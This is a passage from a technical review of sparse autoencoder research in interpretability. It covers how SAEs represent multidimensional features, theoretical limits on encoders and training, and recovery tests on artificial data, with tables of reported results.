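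This result matters most because real features probably vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the strongest component of their day and month features was intensity, which changes the radius of the circle, so the shape is closer to a cone than to a ring. If the loss on each feature levels off at 2d_i latents, β is effectively infinite and the wasteful regime cannot occur. If d_i = 2 for every feature, an SAE would find one feature for every four latents, and an SAE ten times as wide would find ten times as many features.

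The cause of the plateau is less clear, and how far the result generalizes depends on it. The L1 penalty still favors tiling when the radius varies, because doubling a point's distance from the origin doubles both sums in the circle example. The encoder is a more likely cause. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5, so it cannot cover the same narrow range of angles at every radius.

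A TopK encoder without biases does not have this limitation. Doubling the input doubles every latent's activation, so their ranking does not change and the same latents stay active. The plateau may therefore not occur in TopK SAEs, which the shape experiments did not include. Michaud and colleagues were also unsure how ripples in extra dimensions would affect the plateau, and they did not settle whether SAEs trained on real networks tile.

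### How many directions a feature needs

For SAEs that limit the number of active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi proved a lower bound on tiling. Take all the points of feature i at distance t from the origin, and suppose the SAE must rebuild each of them to within ε using at most k latents. If k is below d_i, the number of decoder directions it needs is at least

C · (t/ε)^((d_i − k)/k)

where the constant C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches d_i, a set of d_i axes rebuilds every point exactly. (The theorem lets activations be negative. With nonnegative activations the axes take 2d_i latents.)

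For an error of a tenth of the radius, the bound grows as follows, leaving out C:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = d_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| d_i = 2 | 10 | 2 directions suffice | 2 |
| d_i = 4 | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| d_i = 8 | 10 million | 1,000 | 8 |

When k = 1, each nonnegative latent covers 5.7 degrees of a circle on either side of its direction, so covering the whole circle takes 32 latents.

The theorem requires the points to fill at least a small region of the sphere in the feature's subspace. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays lie along seven separate rays, then seven directions reconstruct them exactly and the bound does not apply.

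A TopK SAE with a budget of k = 64 active latents has far more than it needs for one four-dimensional feature, but those 64 must also represent every other active feature. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the bound to inputs with noise and several features, but only when the total budget is below d_i, the dimension of feature i. The bound therefore does not prove that SAEs with ordinary settings must tile.

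In their experiment with artificial data, they counted how many TopK latents accounted for 90% of a feature's reconstruction. With 64 active latents per input, the count was about 32 for 16-dimensional features and about 8 for four-dimensional ones. Both counts equal two latents per dimension, which is also where Michaud and colleagues saw the loss level off. With 32 active latents, the count rose to 647 for 16-dimensional features but stayed near 8 for four-dimensional ones, and reconstruction got worse. So TopK SAEs can learn a feature's axes, but a tight limit on active latents can push them into tiling, starting with the features that have the most dimensions.

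An L1 penalty encourages extra directions even without a limit. If the dictionary already contains perpendicular axes for the subspace, the penalty shrinks every active coordinate by λ, leaving an error of length λ√d_i when all the coordinates are active. A new latent lowers the loss if the error along its direction exceeds λ, which is true of a diagonal direction whenever d_i is at least 2. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding any direction in the subspace other than the axes lowers the loss, as long as λ is below t/√d_i. Like Dorrell's proof, theirs assumes the best possible code for each input, so it describes the objective and not what a trained encoder achieves.

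### Grouping latents into blocks

If the trouble comes from counting latents individually, one remedy is to count them in groups. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) divides its latents into blocks of r. On each input it keeps the s blocks with the largest overall response and sets the others to zero. Within an active block, the coordinates can take any values, including negative ones, without adding to the sparsity count. A separate penalty on each block's combined encoder and decoder matrix shrinks unneeded dimensions.

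Dalili and Mahdavi studied data consisting of one feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, with r at least d_i and only one active block. They proved that, if the penalty is small enough, every best solution uses the same block for almost all inputs, and that this block spans exactly the feature's subspace. No method could recover more, since the data do not determine the axes within the subspace. The proof does not cover inputs with several features, where the encoder also has to choose the right blocks.

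An experiment on GPT-2 compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs that had the same number of decoder directions. SASA used 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active.

| | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first-letter features, full cases | 8.7% | 21.4% for the best |
| Absorption in ten concept families (days, colours, countries and so on) | 23.9% | 46.4% for the best |
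| Accuracy in predicting which family member is present | 86.2% | 68.9% for the best |
| Language-model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.6% to 99.7% |
| Score for how well a written description predicts activity | 83.2% | 86.3% to 88.4% |

The blocks may not match true features, even though they lower absorption, because grouping reduces splitting but makes it easier for the SAE to merge separate features. For example, one block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block's space. That could be one multidimensional feature, or several one-dimensional features that the SAE merged because a block has room for all of them.

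The penalty on unneeded dimensions only partly corrects this. On artificial data, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, but the correct value was 1. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. The size of a learned block is therefore a poor estimate of d_i, especially for low-dimensional features.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied the same idea to image models. It tested three kinds of block SAE and measured how many bits each needed to describe the activations. All three gave shorter descriptions than SAEs with separate directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. A shorter description is better evidence than low reconstruction error because description length also includes the bits needed for the code. But SASA's blocks overestimated small dimensions, so the figure of two to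 four needs to be tested on data with known features.

Blocks of equal size also leave open how to handle features that differ in dimension. An ordinary TopK SAE has a similar problem because it allows k latents whether the active features have five dimensions in total or fifty. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design relies on an assumption about how features are laid out and can find only features that fit that assumption. They examined features of unequal dimension and features that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. SAEs whose design ignored these properties failed to recover such features, while a design that accounted for both found features the others missed. Switching SAE types can therefore change which features appear, even on the same activations.

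### One compact group or many patches

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how ordinary SAEs represent a whole manifold. They distinguish two clean solutions. In the global solution, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is active everywhere on the manifold. In the local solution, each latent is active on its own patch, as in the circle with 24 latents. They call the intermediate case dilution, in which many redundant latents overlap and no small group accounts for the shape.

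Their theorem shows that capture works when the dictionary contains k latents that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, reconstruction is good, and the coherence μ is below 1/(2k − 1), the same condition as in the earlier guarantee for unique codes. But the theorem assumes an ideal search for the code, and it does not show that training would produce the right latents.

To test what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on data built from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, they broke the shapes into patches, as Dalili and Mahdavi's bound would suggest. With more, they showed dilution, since a larger budget allows a compact group of latents but does not favor one. The bound does not predict dilution because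 it gives only the minimum number of latents needed.

They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and chose latents one at a time to reconstruct known manifolds such as temperature, colour and years. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents required by the manifold's dimension, which suggests dilution. For the years manifold, some latents were active for years with a particular last digit, and others for years in a particular decade. All the SAEs analysed had an explained variance above 0.85, so good overall reconstruction did not prevent this fragmentation.

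If a feature is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures for doing this on three manifolds, using three latents from each. The cosine similarity of decoder directions failed to separate the groups, while measures based on when latents are active did better. One of these, the Ising model from physics, gives each pair of latents a coupling that is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, after allowing for all the other latents. The couplings can therefore reveal both capture, which makes them positive, and tiling, which makes them negative. The test covered only nine latents, but the failure of cosine similarity is easy to explain, because latents that serve as axes for a subspace can be perpendicular.

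Engels and colleagues may have found so few multi-dimensional features partly because of how they searched. They grouped latents by cosine similarity because they argued that an SAE would cover such a feature with many similar directions. This method would find a circle covered that way, but it could miss a feature that the SAE represents with perpendicular axes. Michaud and colleagues observed this kind of representation when the feature's radius varied.

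## Mathematical results: what the encoder and training can reach

Even when the true dictionary is the best possible one, an SAE may not learn it. Its encoder has to compute each code with one matrix multiplication and one threshold, and gradient descent has to find good weights from a random start.

### The amortisation gap

In amortised inference, one trained encoder replaces a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes for the same inputs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that an SAE always has such a gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The gap exists even if a separate search for each input would recover every code exactly.

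Suppose each latent i returns f_i exactly. Before the threshold, its reading is f_i plus a_ij · f_j for every other active feature j, where a_ij is a fixed number. When only features i and j are active, the reading must equal f_i, so a_ij must be zero. The M × M matrix of these numbers is therefore the identity, which has rank M. But every reading is computed from the d coordinates of x, so the matrix has rank at most d, which is less than M, a contradiction.

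The inputs with two active features are enough to derive the contradiction. TopK and JumpReLU latents also output their reading when active, so the same limit applies to them.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues describe it as a worst-case result about recovering every K-sparse code exactly. It is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder gets most randomly drawn codes approximately right.

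An encoder that gets the values wrong could still detect which features are active. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied detection for features that are independently on or off, with noise added to x. If w_i overlaps with another feature's direction without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection of x gives the exact probability that feature i is active. The reason is explaining away. When x points partly along w_i, feature i or an overlapping feature j may be responsible, so other evidence for j makes i less likely, and a single projection does not contain all the evidence. Like the amortisation gap theorem, this result rules out exact answers but not good approximations.

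### The price of a linear read-out

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a linear read-out needs. It must return every feature value to within ε, on every input with at most K active features and values between −1 and 1. A nonlinear search needs a dimension of order K log(M/K), as in the earlier results on known directions. A linear read-out needs

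d ≥ C · (K²/log K) · log(M/K)

where C depends on ε, and a dimension of order K² log M is enough.

The upper bound comes from making all overlaps small. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/K, then K active features together cause an error below ε. The largest cosines between random directions are around √(log M / d), so random directions meet this condition when d is of order (K/ε)² log M.

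The lower bound is harder to prove because the read-out need not use the features' own directions. Two overlapping features can be read perfectly if each read-out vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues again use the rank of the table of readings. A low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Applying this to every large subset of features gives many interfering pairs, and therefore at least one feature whose reading is shifted in the same direction by K others. A bias and an activation function barely change the bound, so it also applies to SAE encoders.

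In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. About 920 dimensions suffice for nonlinear recovery, but a linear read-out needs about 20,000. A typical hidden layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

These figures set all the constants to 1, so they only indicate the scale. The larger one has a further problem, because the lower bound holds only for ε above √5 · K^(3/2)/√M, which is 2.2 in this example. A read-out that always returned zero would never be wrong by more than 1, so the theorem sets no limit here. With 14 active features instead of 100, the bound holds for any ε above 0.12, and the formulas give about 160 and 830 dimensions.

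The quadratic price is also a worst case, because the read-out must work even for the K features that interfere most. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead took random directions and a set of active features chosen without regard to them. Without noise, all readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

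d ≥ (2K/ε²) · ln(2M/δ)

The required number of dimensions grows only linearly with K, because interference from random directions partly cancels, but the constants are large. For a million features with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, not far below the 20,000 from the worst-case formula.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 34 active features out of 16,384 in 768 dimensions. If the feature directions are random and each active feature has a value of 1, interference has a standard deviation of √(34/768), or about 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, about 140 inactive features would appear active. With a threshold of 0.8, only about one would, but the read-out would miss about six of the 34 active ones. So one-step encoding makes noticeable errors at this scale, but it could still detect most active features if the SAE had learned their directions.

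### What better encoders gained

O'Neill and colleagues tested other encoders on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active features per input. They scored the estimated feature values by their correlation with the true values, averaged over matched pairs.

| What the methods were given | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The true feature values, as training targets | An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
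| The true directions | The extra layer gained nearly 10%, and optimising each code separately did best |
| Only the activation vectors | Sparse coding estimated the values over 10% better than the SAE, and the extra layer barely helped |

In the last case, both alternatives also learned the directions about 10% better than the SAE did.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models on GPT-2 activations and had a language model predict each latent's activity from a written description. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the model with the extra layer and around 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. Sparse coding had done best on artificial data, and they suspect that they trained it poorly on GPT-2. The result weakens the worry that powerful encoders find unnatural features, but it doesn't show that the network's later layers can use the features those encoders find.

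Vompa added correction steps to a TopK SAE. Each step measures what the reconstruction still misses, adjusts all the activations, and keeps the 32 largest. On the image model CLIP, 16 steps raised explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, explained variance stayed at 0.999, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.132, compared with 0.100 without the correction steps. With Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, the increase was only 0.041. More computation in the encoder is therefore not enough by itself, and the best kind of search depends on the network.

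The learned dictionary may matter more than the encoder. On artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered feature values almost perfectly by searching with the true dictionary. The same search with an SAE's learned dictionary did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because the learned directions were wrong.

However, they replaced the encoder only after training. As Vafaii and colleagues point out, the codes shape every update of the dictionary during training, so a poor encoder may have contributed to the poor directions. O'Neill and colleagues got better directions with better encoders, which supports this. But classical dictionary learning, which searches for each code throughout training, also failed in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests with 5,000 features. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

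### How training gets stuck

Tang and colleagues studied what SAE training minimises as features become very rare. If each feature is active with probability p, the loss is

L = p · (c_1‖w_1 − ŵ_1‖² + … + c_M‖w_M − ŵ_M‖²) + terms of order p²

Here ŵ_i is the SAE's reconstruction of the direction w_i, and c_i depends on the size of feature i and its share of the inputs. The sum is the simplified loss described earlier. Many wrong dictionaries also bring this loss to zero, and training may not reach zero at all.

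In one example, two equally frequent features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents keeps only the larger activation. Latent A has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). Latent B is never active. Either feature gives A an activation of 1, so the SAE returns (½, ½) for both. The squared error is ½ for each feature, but it would be zero if each feature had its own latent.

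Gradient descent stays at this point for three reasons:

- **A's decoder.** The error is (½, −½) for feature 1 and (−½, ½) for feature 2, so the two updates cancel.
- **A's encoder.** Both errors are perpendicular to A's decoder direction, so making A slightly more or less active wouldn't reduce them.
- **Latent B.** B is never active, so it receives no gradient at all.

No other setting of A would give a lower loss while B is dead. The improvement has to come from B, which can't learn.

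The trap depends on the features being equally frequent. If feature 1 is more common, the updates to A no longer cancel, and A turns towards feature 1 and away from feature 2. B can then learn feature 2, provided its reading for that feature is positive. A turns slowly when the frequencies are nearly equal.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Tang and colleagues call this kind of sharing "absorption", using the word more broadly than usual to cover any latent that serves several features. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to feature directions that must be known in advance.

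Dead latents can revive on their own, but this may take a long time. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracked them during training on artificial activations. Latents that had failed to rank in the top k revived mainly because the live latents' activations shrank. Latents whose readings were always negative revived much more slowly. With strong outliers in the activations, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

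A live latent can also learn a rare feature too slowly, because its decoder direction changes only on inputs where the latent is active. With ordinary gradient descent, a feature active on one input in 10,000 therefore gets a thousandth of the average update of a feature active on one input in ten. Vafaii and colleagues proved that a different update rule, which roughly divides each latent's update by its expected frequency, gives rare and common features the same learning rate near the solution.

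They combined this rule with a step-by-step search for the codes. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 524,000 latents, the combination matched the Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting given concepts from single latents. It needed about 6 million training tokens, versus 8 billion for Gemma Scope. Because the two methods differ in both encoder and learning rule, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

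### Matching firing rates to feature frequencies

A latent that is active exactly when its feature is must fire as often as the feature occurs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* tests the reverse: whether a latent held at a certain firing rate will learn a feature of similar frequency. Let p be the feature's frequency and q the latent's firing rate. In experiments with random directions and three active features per input, latents learned features when q lay within a band. The paper's theory puts this band at

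p ≲ q ≲ min(√p, d · p)

where ≲ ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The paper calls this effect neuron resonance.

If all features are equally frequent, p is K/M, and the two upper limits are equal when d is around √M. The limit is √p for larger d and d · p for smaller d, where the band narrows as d falls. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and three active per input, the band runs from about 0.02% to 1.4%.

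According to the paper, real networks should have a narrow band because they have far more features than dimensions. But by its formula, the band is narrow only if the number of features M exceeds roughly d², where d is the number of dimensions. For a 768-dimensional layer, that is about 590,000 features.

Feature frequencies are unknown in practice, so the paper's training method, Group Bias Adaptation, covers a whole range of firing rates:

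1. It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, with target rates such as 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on down to 0.01%.
2. Gradient descent trains the weights to reduce reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, and leaves the biases alone.
3. Every 50 steps, the method lowers the bias of any latent that fires more often than its group's target, and raises the bias of any latent that almost never fires.

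The last step also gives dead latents a way back that doesn't depend on the gradient.

### What the recovery theorem requires

The paper proves a recovery theorem for a simplified version with one group and a fixed bias. With high probability, every feature gets a latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as M grows, after a constant number of training steps. The main assumptions are:

- The feature directions are random, with Gaussian entries.
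- Feature values are nonnegative, and K stays fixed as M grows.
- Any two features rarely occur together. Among inputs with feature i, the share that also contain feature j must be far below 1/√M.
- All features have nearly the same frequency, up to logarithmic factors.
- The encoder and decoder share weights, and the SAE's output is so small that latents don't affect one another's training.

The third assumption excludes parent and child features, and the fourth excludes power-law frequencies. The last assumption removes all competition between latents, so each one moves towards a weighted average of the inputs on which it fires.

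This averaging explains the limit d · p. Inputs that contain feature i pull the latent towards w_i, while the other inputs that activate the latent pull it in scattered directions. When the latent is far from w_i, each step multiplies the cosine similarity between the two by about (d · p)/q, so the similarity grows only if q is well below d · p.

The theorem also requires a very wide SAE:

m ≳ M · q^(−K/(1−ε)²)

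where ε is a small constant. The short form of the theorem omits the minus sign, but the full version implies it, and so does the argument behind the bound. For a latent to fire at rate q, its threshold must be about √(2 ln(1/q)) standard deviations of its reading. With m/M random latents available per feature, the one best aligned with feature i starts with an alignment of about √(2 ln(m/M)) on the same scale. If K features are active with equal values of 1/√K, feature i contributes 1/√K of that alignment to the reading. To reach the threshold, m/M must be at least q^(−K).

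The SAE must be very wide because q is so small. For K = 3, the full theorem limits q to about M^(−2/3), since the limit approaches √p only for large K. The width must then be at least M³, or more than four trillion latents for 16,384 features. With equal feature values and K = 1 or 2, no firing rate satisfies the conditions, so the theorem doesn't cover the easiest cases. The paper's experiments worked with far smaller SAEs, such as 262,000 latents for 65,536 features.

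The theorem also guarantees only that directions are recovered. A latent that fires ten times as often as its feature has a precision of at most 10%, even if its direction is perfect. A wide band therefore makes it easier to find directions but doesn't ensure that the latents detect the features.

### Known features and language models

One test in the paper shows how a fixed k can fail. The test uses 128 features in 42 dimensions, and each feature is active on about 9% of inputs. Half the inputs have three active features and half have 20. All the SAEs have 8,192 latents.

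| Training method | Features recovered, cut-off 0.9 | Features recovered, cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, k = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, k = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, wide range of rates | 100% | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, unsuitable rates | 3.9% | 38.3% |

When k is too large, TopK still finds nearly every feature, but most of its directions are off by 26 to 37 degrees. It recovers features well when k equals the largest number of active features, and the test includes no smaller k. Group Bias Adaptation doesn't need this number, but it fails badly when its target rates don't suit the data.

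The paper's next experiments used SAEs with 66,000 latents trained on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than an L1 SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it had higher explained variance (0.90, against 0.87 for the next best) and a lower absorption score (0.004, against 0.016) than six other types of SAE with broadly similar L0. It was no better at detecting concepts from a few latents.

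Agreement between training runs is a more direct check on recovery. The researchers trained the SAEs from six random starts and counted the latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to some latent in another run. With Group Bias Adaptation, 0.37% of latents met this threshold, compared with 0.32% for TopK. L1 SAEs usually agreed more across runs than either, except among the most strongly activating latents.

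If every run had found all the features almost exactly, as the theorem guarantees, each feature would have a matching latent in every run. But only about 240 latents (0.37% of 66,000) had a match in every run, so the layer would have at most about 240 features. That is implausibly few for a language model, so the guarantee very probably fails here.

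## Tests on artificial data with independent features

Researchers can check an SAE against known features by generating the activation vectors themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are active on each input, add those features up and train an SAE on the sums. Because these data follow the sparse feature model exactly, an error in that model can't explain any features the SAE misses. If the SAE recovers the features, the training method can find features with those particular frequencies, values and directions, but a language model's activations may still have a different structure.

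The simplest tests use one-dimensional features that activate independently. The data contain no hierarchies or manifolds, so any failure must come from overlapping directions, rare features, or the SAE's design and training.

### The 2022 experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early test of this kind at the AI company Conjecture and published it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as features. Each input had five active features on average, with values between 0 and 1, and some features were active more often than others. They describe the features as correlated, but they drew the feature frequencies once and then switched each feature on or off independently for each input.

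An ordinary L1 SAE with 512 latents recovered the feature directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the authors. This worked for L1 penalties within a range spanning a factor of about ten. With a smaller penalty, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well but recovered the features poorly.

SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features did almost as well. This is compatible with Dorrell's result that spare latents turn into latents for combinations of features. Here, 512 features form about 131,000 pairs, and a typical pair occurs together on only one input in 10,000, so using a few thousand spare latents for combinations would help little.

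The main objection is that the data had only twice as many features as dimensions. Conjecture listed this among the possible reasons the same diagnostics looked different on a small language model, along with noise, too little training and unrealistic feature frequencies.

### A more crowded space

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension. Features activated independently, with 20 active on an average input and their values scattered around 1. The researchers gave four types of SAE the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20). They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, a looser threshold than the usual 0.9.

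In one setting, each feature was active on one input in 160. In the other, the frequency varied by feature, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000.

| | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| Features recovered by JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |
| Explained variance | about 0.67 for the three that failed | about 0.71 for all four |

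When feature frequencies were unequal, nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, as the allocation model predicts. Matryoshka SAEs found somewhat more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

This setting leaves practical methods almost no room for error, because recovering sparse codes from known random directions takes on the order of K ln(M/K) dimensions, about 102 here, and the data have 100. The features are still identifiable in principle. Any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds for K = 20, and an unlimited search could find the right codes.

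In such a crowded space, good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary contains the true features. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the features, the one closest to a given activation vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If we pick 20 directions one after another in this way, they explain roughly 85% of the variance, allowing for smaller gains at later steps. The failing SAEs explained only 67%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw a related effect on their benchmark, where SAEs that search for codes step by step improved reconstruction without learning the true features.

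Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since three of the four SAE types failed even with independent features. This doesn't follow, because difficulty also depends on how crowded the features are. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations, with L0 between 80 and 320. If the true M equaled the number of latents and the true K equaled L0, K ln(M/K) would lie between about 550 and 1,740, below the number of dimensions. Real activations could be less crowded than this artificial data, even if they are harder in other ways.

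### Right directions, wrong codes

TopK's 99.9% score covers only the directions, and its codes are probably much worse. Suppose the encoder projects each activation vector onto the true directions. Interference from the active features then adds an error with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, to the projections for some 3,180 inactive features. By a rough calculation, the 20 largest projections would include only about seven of the 20 active features. An SAE could thus have nearly perfect directions but an F1 of about a third for identifying active features.

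Training can learn the correct directions despite such poor codes because it averages over many inputs, so the updates caused by false activations point in different directions and mostly cancel. The encoder doesn't benefit from this averaging when it computes a code, because it must identify the active features from each input separately.

The results for unequal frequencies support this reading. The most frequent 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all feature activity. If those were the features TopK recovered, the missing directions would barely reduce its explained variance. But its explained variance was only about 0.71, so most of the error must come from the codes. For the other three SAE types, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the activity. Those SAEs also reached 0.71, so latents that match no true feature must have contributed a good part of the reconstruction.

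It is unclear why TopK did so much better than BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents on every input leaves fewer other solutions for training to find, but they did not test this. The explanation is a little surprising because the number of active features varied between inputs, which should suit BatchTopK.

The ranking may also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which adds correlations and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best at recovering features. TopK showed no special advantage on real activations.

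### How far recovery exceeds the guarantee

Peng and colleagues tested their recovery principle on the artificial data mentioned earlier, with M = 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions and K = 8 features active per input. These data are much less crowded, since K ln(M/K) is about 50, a tenth of the number of dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents and varied both k and how steeply feature frequency falls with rank.

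The odds of choosing the feature of rank i were proportional to i^−s, with s between 0.8 and 2.4 (s is 1 + α in the frequency law used so far). Because every input must contain eight features, the features' actual frequencies differ from these odds. At s = 1.6, the most common feature is active on about nine inputs in ten, and the rarest on about one in 64,000.

Their score is based on the theorem's prediction that SAEs find features in order of frequency. They ranked the features by frequency and found the longest initial stretch of the ranking in which the SAE recovered at least 90% of the features. They calculated this score once for directions, with a cut-off of 0.9, and once for activations, with an F1 of at least 0.8 on new data.

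The theorem promises little at these widths. Even if its constant C were 1, far below the value in the proof, it would cover only the following number of features at a width of 2,048:

| s | Features covered if C = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | no guarantee |
| 1.2 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 24 |
| 2.4 | 120 |

The SAEs' agreement with one another suggests how far they exceeded this bound. Two latents are counted as matching if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.8. At s = 1.6 and k = 8, between 93.6% and 96.1% of the latents in SAEs with 128 to 2,048 latents had a match in every wider SAE. At a width of 2,048, that is more than 1,900 latents, while the theorem with C = 1 would guarantee 24. The SAEs could agree because they made the same mistakes, but their scores against the true features also show recovery well beyond the bound.

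The SAEs tolerated some error in k, but a k far below 8 reduced the agreement between activations especially, even where directions still agreed. We would expect this if a latent keeps pointing along its feature but is active only on inputs where that feature is among the few strongest.

### Testing recovered features by intervention

The experiments so far used randomly drawn directions, but a trained network learns its directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* therefore trained a small network to compress 32 independent features into eight dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, and the loss gave some features more weight than others. The network represented only the 22 most important features, so these are the ones an SAE should find.

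The study then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations, three for each value of k.

| k | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered, cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Reconstruction improved as recovery of the true directions got worse. An average input has only about one of the 22 features active, so even k = 4 allows more active latents than it needs. In eight dimensions, eight latents can reconstruct any activation vector exactly if the dictionary's directions cover the space well. With k = 9 or 13, the limit therefore does not push the SAE toward the true directions.

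L1 SAEs showed the same pattern. Recovery rose from 15% to 77% as the penalty grew and L0 fell from about 15 to 4. The L1 SAEs also underestimated feature values. Re-optimizing the activations while keeping the same latents active raised them by 22.5% on average, but barely changed them for TopK SAEs.

The study tested whether the recovered latents work by presenting inputs with one active feature, setting the matching latent to zero, and measuring how the network's output changed. With k = 4, the typical effect on the active feature was about 170 times the average effect on the others. But for two of the 22 features, the matching latent was never active when the feature was, so zeroing it had no effect.

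With k = 13, the matching latent was never active for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's summary presents this as a failure of up to 77% of features that pass the 0.9 cut-off. That is misleading, because most features in this SAE did not pass it. Of the 17, the text names only one that passed.

The k = 13 results changed in a repeat run with deterministic settings. The SAE recovered 18 of the 22 directions, and three of the matching latents were never active. With k = 4, it again recovered all 22 directions, and two of the matching latents were again never active. The k = 13 results thus depend heavily on details of training, while the k = 4 results look more stable.

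All five failures in the repeat run were of the kind described earlier, in which two features with opposite directions match the same latent. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and their shared latent was active only for feature 1. Forcing the latent to a negative value still produced feature 8 in the output, so the direction was good enough for steering the network even though the latent could not detect that feature.

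The SAE may still have had a working latent for feature 8. The study tested only the closest latent, ignoring sign. With 128 latents for 22 features, another may have pointed in the right direction and been active at the right times. The study could have looked for such a latent by using a score that accounts for sign.

### Why the results differ

Shi and colleagues caution that recovery percentages from different data and matching rules do not measure the same rate. The matching cut-offs alone range from 0.8 to 0.95. Comparing the conditions is more useful. For the tests with random directions, the table also gives a rough estimate of how much variance K directions could explain if we picked them greedily from M random ones.

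| | Features, dimensions, active | K ln(M/K) divided by d | Explained by random directions | Directions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512, 256, 5 | 0.09 | 15% | nearly all, with a suitable L1 penalty |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096, 512, 8 | 0.10 | 15% | far more than guaranteed, with TopK |
| *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* | 256, 64, 8 | 0.43 | 55% | none, with L1 |
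| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200, 100, 20 | 1.02 | 85% | 99.9% with TopK, almost none with the other three |

The diffuse-phase row is for the condition without nested features. No feature in any of its 20 runs had a latent with a cosine similarity above the 0.95 cut-off, and the median best similarity was 0.58. As in the study's other runs, reconstruction was almost perfect but the codes were far too dense, here by a factor of about 15. These results show good reconstruction without recovery more clearly than an explained variance of 0.67 does, since that leaves a third of the variance in noiseless data unexplained.

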